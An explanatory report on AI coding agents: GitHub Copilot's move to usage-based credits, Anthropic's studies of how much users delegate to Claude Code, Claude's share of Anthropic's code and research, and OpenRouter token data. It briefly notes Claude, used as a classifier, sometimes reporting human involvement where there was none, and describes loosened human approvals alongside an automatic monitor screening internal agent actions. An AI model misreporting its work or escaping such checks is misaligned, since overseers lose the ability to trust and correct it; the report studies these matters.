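A job's length did not affect the charge, because under its published rules GitHub counted only the customer's prompts, not the agent's tool calls. Copilot's cloud agent was at first an exception, since it could use several premium requests on one prompt, but in July 2025 GitHub fixed its charge at one premium request per job, however complex (GitHub, 2025).

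The $39-a-month Pro+ plan included 1,500 premium requests, or 2.6 cents each. A prompt to Opus 4.6 used three of them, so it cost the customer about 8 cents. At Anthropic's list prices, a short chat question on that model costs under a cent, while the 50-step coding task described earlier costs $1.45, mostly for rereading the record of its earlier steps. A customer who spent the whole allowance on such tasks could run 500 a month, which would have cost $726 at list prices.

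Customers had good reason to pack more work into each prompt. Increments of Increments' *Tips for Batching Requests in GitHub Copilot's Agent Mode* points out that everything the agent does before it stops counts as one request, and that clicking "Continue" when it pauses is free. Combining five 20-step jobs into one prompt would therefore cut the customer's charge from five requests to one. But on Opus 4.6 the combined session would cost $4.10 to run, compared with about $2.31 for five separate sessions, because the agent would reread the record of the earlier jobs while doing the later ones.

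### The pause in April 2026

On 20 April 2026, GitHub (2026) stopped accepting new subscribers to its Student, Pro and Pro+ plans, though the free plan stayed open. It also tightened usage limits and removed the Opus models from the $10 Pro plan. Customers could cancel and get a refund.

GitHub said that long sessions, often several at once, used far more computing than the plans allowed for. The company wrote that just a few requests now often cost more than a customer paid for the plan. Seven tasks like the one in the example together cost more than the $10 plan.

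GitHub had already added two limits on top of premium requests. A session limit was meant to prevent overload at busy times, and a weekly limit to control long jobs running in parallel. Both counted tokens, weighted by model, rather than requests, so customers could run out of usage while they still had premium requests left.

A week later, on 27 April according to *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026), the company announced that it would drop the premium request. "Agentic usage is becoming the default", GitHub (2026) wrote, adding that it had been absorbing much of the rising cost. The announcement gives no figures for the cost absorbed or the share of customers who used agents.

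### How the credits work

Since 1 June 2026, Copilot has charged in AI credits worth one cent each. It multiplies a job's input, output and cached tokens by the model's rates and converts the total into credits. Code completions are still unlimited on paid plans and use no credits.

GitHub first planned to give each plan credits equal to its subscription price, so the $10 plan would have included 1,000 credits. Customers objected that these wouldn't last long. In May, GitHub (2026) added a $100 plan called Max and what it calls a flex allotment, which it can change as the cost of AI changes.

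| Plan | Monthly price | Base credits | Flex credits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Pro+ | $39 | 3,900 | 3,100 | 7,000 |
| Max | $100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The example task uses 145 credits at Opus 4.6 rates. The Pro plan's base credits pay for about seven such tasks a month, and the flex credits bring that to ten. Together, the 1,500 credits would pay for about 1,800 short chat questions. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, unused credits expire at the end of the month, so customers can't save them for a large project.

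Opus 4.6 was no longer on Copilot's price list by late November, but Opus 5 has the same rates. The next table calculates the task's price from the rates in GitHub's *How model pricing works* and rounds to the nearest whole task.

| Model | Credits per task | Tasks on Pro's base credits | Tasks with flex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 290 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 145 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 132 | 8 | 11 |
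| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41 | 24 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 | 344 | 517 |

Each row assumes the same number of tokens and steps. Anthropic's newer models split text into more tokens, which would reduce the Claude figures by about a quarter, and a small model may need more steps or fail. Still, a Pro subscriber's choice of model now matters more than their choice of plan. Switching from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5.5 gives three and a half times as many tasks for the same $10.

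Credits also move a risk from GitHub to the customer. Bai and colleagues found that the cost of the same problem varies widely from one run to the next. Under premium requests, GitHub covered the extra cost of an expensive run. Now the customer does, and a failed run costs as much as a successful one of the same length. This differs from Jensen Huang's idea that customers would pay for finished work, since Copilot's customers pay for computing.

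### Why agents break a flat fee

A flat fee works when customers cost similar amounts to serve, or when even the heaviest users can't use very much. Chat use is limited by how fast people can type and read. A person who sent a short question every two minutes, eight hours a day, for 21 working days would send about 5,000 questions, which would cost $42 on Opus 4.6. Hardly anyone keeps up that pace for a month.

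An agent keeps working while the person does something else, and one person can run several. If a developer keeps four agents busy for the same hours and each task takes ten minutes, the agents complete about 4,000 tasks a month at a cost of roughly $5,850, or 140 times the maximum for chat. Few developers work like this, partly because somebody has to check the results, but a few are enough to make a flat fee fail.

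Suppose 100 subscribers pay $10 each. Ninety-five of them cost the company $4 each, and the other five run ten agent tasks a day. The light users cost $380 in total and the heavy users about $1,520, against $1,000 of income. The company could break even by raising the fee to $19, but the light users would be paying that for service that costs $4 to provide. If 45 of them left, the fee would have to rise to about $31. Each increase drives out more of the light users whose fees help cover the cost of the heavy users.

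Charging more for expensive models doesn't solve this either. GitHub tried it with Opus 4.7, counting each prompt as 7.5 premium requests. On Pro+ that came to about 20 cents, far too little to cover a 50-step task but far too much for a question. To recover the task's $1.45 cost, GitHub would have had to charge 56 premium requests for every prompt, even one that only asked what a function does.

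### What customers did

Users complained immediately. TechSpot collected reports of a single prompt that used 171 credits, "a few prompts" that used 700, and a couple of changes to a project that used 5,000, a quarter of the Max plan's monthly allowance. One user who said they were "super cautious" still used 840 credits on the first day. Tom's Hardware's *Github Copilot customers report up to 100-fold price hikes* relays an Ars Technica report about customers who expected enormous bills.

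A hundredfold increase is possible. If the example agent kept going for 150 steps, it would cost about $8 on Opus 4.6, roughly 100 times the 8 cents that a prompt used to cost on Pro+. The cost of the 50-step task rose about 19-fold. These increases apply to people who ran long sessions on expensive models. People with shocking bills are also the most likely to post them, so the reports are weak evidence of how much costs rose for the typical customer.

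Some developers adapted to metered billing. Henri Kinnunen reported using only 161 credits in a productive day by making small, deliberate changes with GPT-5.3-Codex. Even at that rate, 21 working days would take about 3,400 credits, more than twice what the Pro plan includes. Another developer wrote in *GitHub Copilot's metered billing* that he or she expected to pay about €600 more a month but supported the change, calling the old price a subsidy.

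Annual subscribers kept premium requests until their plans expired, but GitHub raised the number deducted for using each model. Notebookcheck called this a stealth change and reported that some allowances ran out up to four times faster. GitHub had announced the increase in April, but probably few annual subscribers read far enough into the announcement to see it.

GitHub gradually reopened sign-ups for individuals from 17 June (*Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening*, 2026). Companies paying by credit card or PayPal had to wait until September. GitHub (2026) also tightened its vetting of new accounts and began charging for each seat before the user gets access. It gave reliability as the reason. The new rules probably also protect it from customers who run up a large bill and don't pay.

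### Company budgets

Under the flat fee, a company could work out its yearly Copilot bill by multiplying the number of seats by the price per seat. It now has to guess how much its developers will use Copilot. Gartner's *GitHub Ends the Era of Subsidized AI Coding for All Customers* (2026) advised software managers to start controlling and tracking spending immediately.

GitHub gave companies some ways to control spending. Companies pool their included credits, so light users offset heavy ones, and an administrator can cap spending for the whole company, a department or a single person. When the pool runs out, the company can either pay for more or stop work. GitHub (2026) made the caps on individual users available the day the new billing began.

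From June to August, existing customers received monthly credits of $30 per seat on the $19 Business plan and $70 per seat on the $39 Enterprise plan. On 1 September the credits fell to $19 and $39, cuts of 37% and 44%, according to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026). This reduced the number of example tasks a Business seat covered from 20 a month to 13. Any company that based its budget on its summer bills would have underestimated its autumn costs.

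Automatic work can use up a team's shared credits without anyone typing a prompt. Copilot reviews code changes at three levels of effort. On 28 September, GitHub was due to move the default from the lowest level, which costs about 25 cents a review, to the middle one, which costs about $1.50. A team of 20 on the Business plan has $380 of credits a month. Two hundred reviews would use $50 of that at the old default and $300 at the new one, before charges for the machines that run them. GitHub would have lost money on this change under a flat fee, but it doesn't now that reviews use up customers' credits.

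### Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI

Other sellers of coding agents ran into the same problem, some of them earlier. In June 2025 Cursor, a code editor built around AI, replaced the 500 fast requests in its $20 plan with $20 of model use, then apologised for the confusion and offered refunds for unexpected charges. Windsurf, another editor, gave up a system much like Copilot's in March 2026, according to *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI kept flat fees but limited the use they covered. Anthropic added weekly caps to Claude Code in August 2025, after some subscribers had left it running day and night. In April 2026 it briefly seemed about to restrict Claude Code to customers paying $100 a month. Willison wrote at the time that it had backed off for the moment, while Tom's Hardware's article on Copilot treats the move as done. OpenAI included its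 Codex agent in ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions, with limits on use, and from October 2025 sold credits to people who reached them.

### Scarce chips, old subsidies and dearer models

GitHub attributes the change to agents. It had an interest in that explanation, because a much more capable product is a better reason for a price rise than having sold below cost would be.

A shortage of computing clearly played a part. GitHub said that it paused sign-ups to serve existing customers, and its session limits were meant to prevent overload. But GitHub could have handled a shortage with those two measures alone. It also changed what it charged for, and it promised to loosen the limits once the new billing started. Individual sign-ups reopened within about three weeks of the switch. That timing suggests the cost of each heavy user worried GitHub at least as much as its supply of chips, although charging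 by the token also reduces demand, so the two concerns are hard to separate.

GitHub also admits to subsidizing Copilot, which fits with the explanation about agents. A company can afford to undercharge for a service that costs it a few dollars a month per user, but agents raised that cost until undercharging became unsustainable. GitHub still offers a discount, with $15 of use for $10 on the Pro plan and $200 for $100 on Max. That use is valued at list prices, and what GitHub pays Anthropic or OpenAI for the tokens is confidential, so it may be making or losing money on either plan.

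Higher model prices explain less of the change than they seem to. Opus 4.7 cost the same per token as Opus 4.6, yet GitHub charged two and a half times as many premium requests for it. Opus 4.7 splits the same text into more tokens, which accounts for about 30%, and much of the rest probably reflects longer runs. Several good models have since become cheaper, but GitHub has not gone back to charging per request.

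GitHub kept code completions unlimited at a flat price, which is the best evidence that agents were the main cause of the change. Completions and agents ran on the same chips, served the same customers and had the same history of low prices. But completions are cheap to run, and how much a person types limits how many they can use.

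## How much work people hand to Claude Code

Long jobs forced GitHub to change its prices, but most instructions to a coding agent lead to short ones. In early 2026, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, according to Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic runs Claude Code, so it can follow a session from start to finish. It can't do that for agents that other companies build on its public API, the interface their programs use to call its models, so for those it took a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls.

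The median turn lasted between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Someone who gives Claude Code 50 instructions every working day would see a turn that long about once a month.

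The figure then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Changes in the mix of users and projects could also have raised the figure in December, so the rise doesn't prove that any one person began to delegate more.

Turn lengths rose smoothly even as new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more independence than users gave them. It cites Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours, though it accepts that time horizons and turn lengths aren't directly comparable. Many users also wouldn't accept the 50% failure rate that the time horizon allows.

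Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded, and its employees probably use the product better than most customers do.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

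By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned it off completely in about 20% of their sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check every action before it runs, so they rarely need to stop the agent, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the two groups may also be different kinds of people. The approval data covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. They may also interrupt it more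 because they give it harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical details or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Training a model to ask less would lengthen its turns without making it more capable, so turn length is a poor basis for comparing products.

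Supervision also loosened in the API sample. Claude judged that 87% of tool calls on very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

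Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. This exaggerates coding's share of the tasks people delegate, because a long task contributes many calls to the sample. If a coding task takes 50 tool calls and a task in any other field takes ten, coding could account for half of the calls but only a sixth of the tasks.

### Who decides what

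Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and judged whether the person or Claude made each one. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished, while execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

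Claude Code users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Even then, users usually handed over only a small piece of work with each prompt.

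Claude did more per prompt for people who knew the subject. It rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A typical prompt from a novice led to five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Experts also bring different work, so expertise alone explains only part of this gap. After allowing for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale added 9% to the actions and 13% to the output. Over four steps, that compounds to about 40% more actions and 63% more output.

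Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Verified success requires hard evidence, such as passing tests, so many of the other sessions may also have gone well. Novices had at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher did in 91 to 92%.

The link between expertise and success is partly built into the ratings. Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude more often or the other way around, so a session that went badly because of a muddled request could lower both scores. Occupation, which the classifier inferred from other clues, mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

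The type of work also changed over the seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing documents and analysing data together rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic estimated what each session's task would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. It considers these estimates rough and uses them mainly for comparison over time. New kinds of users could explain some of the change, since managers, salespeople and lawyers were among the fastest-growing groups.

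The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person types prompts. It leaves out runs started by a script or schedule, which Anthropic says are a "substantial share of activity". Nobody is there to make planning decisions during those runs, so the 70% figure probably overstates people's part in Claude Code's work as a whole.

Another problem is that Anthropic relies on its own model to sort the sessions, and privacy rules limit how far its researchers can check the results by reading transcripts. They did compare the labels with automatic records, and over 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code contained code changes. This supports the labels for kinds of work, but it doesn't test whether the model correctly judged who made a decision.

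People hand whole tasks to chatbots too. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 45% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chatbot, as automated, meaning the user mostly left the task to Claude, and 52% as augmented, meaning the two worked on it together. The automated share had fallen by four percentage points since the previous report, while the longest Claude Code turns were getting longer. Outside research groups, including ones at Stanford and Oxford, later studied about 250,000 conversations from both products. They found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026), but that figure combines the chatbot and the agent.

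### How people supervise a coding agent

Approving every action works for a turn of five actions but not for one of 100. People stop reading the requests, and the agent sits idle whenever they look away. A late answer can also cost money if the cache has expired. Anthropic argues against rules that would require approval of each action, because such rules would slow people down without necessarily making the agent safer. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the Cursor editor offer several other ways to keep control.

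One alternative to judging each command is for the user to set limits once on where the agent can act. In its usual setting, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but it has to ask before it leaves the folder or uses the network.

Planning moves the user's effort to the start of a task. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent can read and search the project but can't change it. It writes a plan, which the user corrects or approves before any editing begins. In October 2025, Cursor added a similar mode that asks questions and then writes a plan the user can edit as a document. In the failing discount code example, a plan that covered both files might have revealed the old codes in capitals before the agent broke them. It would also have let the programmer say whether those codes should still work, which the agent can't learn from the source code alone.

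A user who spots a mistake can stop the agent and tell it what to change. The record stays in the session, so the agent doesn't have to start again. The user can also type a correction while the agent works, and the harness adds it to the context at a later step. Claude Code and Cursor save checkpoints, which let the user restore files to an earlier state. These features make it less risky to skip approvals, although a checkpoint can't recall an email or undo a change to a live database.

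Background runs take place in hosted sandboxes. The cloud version of Codex, which OpenAI launched in May 2025, let a user describe a job, leave, and return to proposed changes with records of the commands and tests. Claude Code and Cursor offer the same. The agent can't easily ask for clarification while the user is away, so a vague instruction causes more problems than it does in a conversation.

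Several agents working on one project could also overwrite each other's edits. Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, can give each agent its own working copy. Cursor 2.0, released in October 2025, used these copies or remote machines to run up to eight agents at once. The developer can give the agents separate jobs, or give them all the same job and keep the best result.

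The person then reviews the finished work, usually as a list of the lines added and removed. The ten steps on the discount code produce only two changes to read. But if a larger change takes 15 minutes to review, a developer can review at most 32 in an eight-hour day, however many agents are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* identifies human review as the new bottleneck. Anthropic also uses models to review code. According to TokenFeed, an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that human reviewers missed.

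Anthropic's own use has grown too large for people to approve each action by hand. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. An automatic check screened every action before it ran. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. Checking that many actions by hand, at one per second, would take about 1,650 full-time staff.

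### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Before Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code added to the company's codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%, according to skybrian-links' *When AI builds itself*, which excerpts an Anthropic essay. In September, it wrote over 90% of contributions, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which cites Anthropic's papers for its planned stock market listing. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in such papers, so the figure is more credible than a marketing claim.

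The share of AI-written code measures who typed the code, not who decided what it should do. If an engineer described a change in detail and Claude wrote every line, the change would count as 100% AI-written. Claude makes most of the execution decisions in ordinary customers' sessions too, while people do most of the planning.

The amount of code is even harder to interpret, because agents can easily produce long programs, including experiments and tests that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Anthropic's engineers each added more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Earlier in the year, the company had reported an eightfold increase and said that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In an internal survey, 130 employees estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and TokenFeed reports that Anthropic thought the true number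 was somewhat lower.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from about 1% in March, and collaborated on more than 90%. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that an AI leads when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work.

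The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divides AI research and development into more than 60 tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. Epoch calls the scale a first attempt and says it may have described some tasks wrongly or left some out. Anthropic's own Claude models both did the work and produced the ratings behind the 26% figure. The company was also campaigning for AI developers to slow down together, and evidence that AI is taking over its own development supports that case. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators from several organisations check such figures.

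From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. According to Globaia, most of the gain came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone.

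METR's estimate is far below the 45-fold growth in code. Writing code is only one part of research, and the rest limits the total gain. If researchers spent half their time on code and Claude reduced that to nothing, they would work only twice as fast. Experiments also have to wait for computing time.

METR had unusual access for an outside group, but Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

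Outside researchers had already questioned the company's productivity survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that AI progress would double if every researcher worked about five times as fast, so a true fourfold gain should have brought Anthropic close to a doubling. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that as late as August, the company said its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The survey answers probably overstated the gain.

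### Public code, other professions and controlled trials

Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of commits (saved sets of changes) in public projects on GitHub, or about 2.6 million a week, according to a count that The Next Web reports. The count covers one agent and leaves out private company code, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 90%. It could also miss agent-written changes that users save under their own names. Still, the gap between the two figures is a strong reason not to treat Anthropic as a typical software company. The share of GitHub projects with signs of any coding agent more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, according to Anthropic.

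Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March, in which 81% had tried a chatbot for research but only 20% had adopted a coding agent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because trying a tool is easier than adopting it, but many of these researchers analyse data with code and had an obvious use for an agent.

Usage counts and surveys can't show how much time agents save. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's use of staff estimates because such estimates are inaccurate. METR had found this in a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

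Earlier trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company gave some of them access to GitHub Copilot, and those developers completed about 26% more tasks. That version of Copilot mainly did code completion, so the result is weak evidence about handing over a whole job. The contrast between the trials also suggests that AI may help less when developers already know a project thoroughly.

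The tools in METR's trial were much weaker than today's agents, so the 19% slowdown can't be applied to 2026. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and found signs of a speed-up, but many developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. AI would probably have saved them the most time on those tasks, so the second trial likely underestimated the gain.

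## What token counts at OpenRouter and Google show

OpenRouter gives a developer's program one interface to more than 400 AI models and passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model. Its records cover traffic from many products, whereas Claude Code's cover only one, so OpenRouter's records allow a comparison between agents and other uses of language models. The payments company Stripe agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter for more than $7 billion, according to Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026).

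### The 2025 study

In December 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues published an analysis of more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. They worked from one record per model call, without seeing what anyone wrote. Each record gave the time, the model, the number of input and output tokens, the delay, and whether the model called a tool. A ten-step coding task would appear as ten separate records.

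Average input grew from about 1,500 tokens per request in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, and average output grew from about 150 to 400. Programming caused most of the growth in input. Programming requests routinely had more than 20,000 input tokens, while the input length of other requests stayed fairly flat. Output grew mostly because of reasoning tokens, which count as output.

Reasoning models' share of all tokens rose from almost nothing at the start of 2025 to more than half. The share includes every token sent to such a model, even for a one-line question. AI companies were also replacing their older models with reasoning models, so the share would have risen even if people's requests had not changed.

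Programming rose from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to over 50%. OpenRouter sorts traffic by subject by running about 0.25% of it through a Google text classifier, which uses at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. An agent's input begins with the harness's instructions, so those characters may not include the task. A sales report written with a coding agent could easily count as programming. The 11% is also less certain than the 50% because consistent labels date only from May 2025.

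The most direct evidence about agents is the share of tokens from requests that ended in a tool call, which also rose during 2025. In the discount-code example, nine of the agent's ten steps end in a tool call. But a chatbot's web search counts too, and a spike in the share in May 2025 came largely from one big account.

One customer can plausibly do that. OpenRouter handled 127 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), or about 2.4 trillion in an average week. That weekly total would cover 1.4 million of the 50-step coding tasks described earlier, so a company that ran 20,000 a day would have supplied a tenth of the platform's traffic.

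### Was the median request part of an agent's loop?

Aubakirova and colleagues concluded that "the median LLM request is no longer a simple question" and is now part of an agent-like loop. That would require at least half of all requests to come from such loops. But their evidence is average lengths and shares of tokens, and a few very long requests can raise both. If 90 requests have 1,000 tokens each and ten have 50,000, the average is 5,900, close to the real average. The ten long requests hold 85% of the tokens, but the median is still 1,000.

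The study's other figures point the same way. With an average input of about 6,000 tokens, at most 30% of requests can have had 20,000 or more, even if all the others were empty. Programming prompts were also three to four times as long as general ones. If programming had half of the tokens, it had only 20 to 25% of the requests. (The caption of one chart calls the programming figure a share of queries, but the text calls it a share of tokens.)

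OpenRouter later began labeling traffic as agentic or human, and those labels don't support the claim either. Agentic traffic made up 8% of tokens in October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026), and 19% that December. The average agentic request in December was 11 times as long as a human one, so agents probably made only a few percent of that month's requests.

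Aubakirova and colleagues forecast that agents would soon account for most inference. Within a year, agents accounted for most tokens on OpenRouter.

### How OpenRouter tells agents from people

Every month, OpenRouter gives each API key, the code that identifies a customer's program when it calls a model, a score between 0 and 1. The score combines seven weighted signals, including how often the program calls tools, how much time passes between requests, and how many tools its requests offer the model. OpenRouter labels keys that score 0.5 or more as agentic, keys below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed.

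| | Agentic keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | 86,200 | about 3,500 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that use a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median gap between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Input tokens per output token | 94 | about 8 |

The first four rows are OpenRouter's figures for October 2026. The last row comes from ifanr's *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户* (2026), a Chinese article on the report, and its agentic figure is for November.

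OpenRouter classifies a key as agentic partly because it calls tools often and leaves short gaps, so those two differences from human keys follow from the method. The 24-fold difference in length is better evidence that the two groups do different things, because length isn't among the signals OpenRouter names.

The labels also describe how a key is used without identifying who is behind it. OpenRouter points out that a person could be closely supervising an agentic key. A company's automatic process for sorting invoices might also be labelled agentic, though nobody delegates tasks to it day to day. A developer who uses one key for both chats and agents may get a mixed label.

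On 6 February 2026, agentic keys used more tokens than human keys for the first time. According to 新智元's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), human tokens had grown 2.8-fold by 10 August, while agentic tokens had grown about 14-fold. By the last full week of November, agentic keys used 8.3 times as many tokens as human keys.

In November, agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens, 54% of spending and 21% of requests. Human keys used about an eighth as many tokens as agentic keys, or roughly a tenth of the total. At October's average request lengths, human keys would have made around 60% of all requests, and mixed keys the rest. So even after a year in which agents came to use most of the tokens, most requests on OpenRouter probably still came from keys that hardly ever use a tool.

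### Why the share of money is lower

At the start of January, a million tokens cost $1.00 on agentic keys and $0.82 on human keys. By early November, the price had fallen to $0.12 on agentic keys and $0.41 on human keys. Agents' tokens became cheap largely because of caching. The share of agents' input that came from a cache rose from 55% in late 2025 to 91% in November 2026, according to ifanr. On OpenRouter, ordinary input costs nearly eight times as much as cached input.

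Token counts treat reread tokens the same as new ones. Agents have 91% of their input cached and use 94 input tokens for each output token, so only about one in ten of their tokens is new. If the other keys had reused nothing, agents would account for only 27% of the platform's new tokens. The other keys do reuse some text, so agents' real share is higher, but it could still be well below their 79% share of all tokens.

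The same data can also give two accurate but different figures for the share of tokens that are cached. In August, PPC Land (2026) reported an a16z chart in which cached prompts made up over 85% of agentic tokens, while the person who first posted the data gave nearly 70%. 新智元 explains that the first figure is a share of all the tokens and the second is an average across requests. The longest requests reuse the most text, so they raise the first figure more than the second.

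The average price of a million paid tokens across the whole platform fell by 84% between early January and late November, from $0.88 to $0.14. According to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), caching accounts for 33 percentage points of that fall, a move to cheaper open-weight models (which anyone can download) for 28, and a growing share of input tokens for 16. Lower launch prices for new models contributed only about three points.

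Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% to 78% in a year, but closed models such as Claude still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. In software work during October and November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 33% of the tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 had 3.5% of the tokens but 27% of the spending, so a ranking by tokens would make it look marginal.

Paid tokens grew 52-fold between early January and late November, but paid spending grew only 8.4-fold. A January forecast of OpenRouter's revenue based on its token growth and January's prices would have been about six times too high. Since early October, weekly spending has lagged behind token growth, and OpenRouter suggests that customers may have started managing their costs more urgently.

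### Whose traffic it is

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, more than five million of them according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Someone who opens the ChatGPT or Gemini app sends nothing through OpenRouter, and neither does a programmer who uses Claude Code on an Anthropic subscription, so the data leaves out most of the world's chats and many of its agents. The missing chats probably affect the share of requests more than the missing agents do, since the big chatbots have around a billion users each and coding agents have far fewer.

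In 2025, role-playing games and other interactive fiction accounted for about 52% of the tokens on open-weight models on OpenRouter. Users may have chosen those models because they have fewer content restrictions. Programming and technology made up over 80% of Claude's tokens on the platform, so data from Claude alone would have shown a very different mix of uses.

OpenRouter handled about 39 times as many tokens in the week of 9 November as in the same week of 2025, while Google's API traffic grew about 4.5-fold over a similar period. Much of OpenRouter's growth must therefore come from developers who moved there or from kinds of use that are unusually common there, and only part of it from growth in AI use generally.

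In June, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, estimated that the company handled roughly 1% of the world's inference, according to SaaStr. OpenRouter was then handling about 28 trillion tokens a week, which would put the world total at about 12 quadrillion a month, more than twice the 5 quadrillion that Goldman Sachs assumes for 2026. Nobody outside the big providers can check either number.

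The people who publish OpenRouter's data also have a stake in agents. Aubakirova, who works at the venture capital firm a16z, designed the 2025 study, analysed the data and wrote the paper, and her colleague Anjney Midha helped frame it. Their firm had invested in OpenRouter. Stripe had completed its purchase of OpenRouter by the time the 2026 report appeared on 8 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026). Stripe sells billing for AI services and payments between machines, so it too would profit from more agents.

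OpenRouter needs accurate token counts for its bills, so the interpretation deserves more suspicion than the numbers.

### Google's monthly totals

Google's token counts cover some of the most widely used AI products in the world, but Google doesn't break them down by use.

| Date | All Google services, per month | API, per minute | API, per month | API share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 9.7 trillion | | | |
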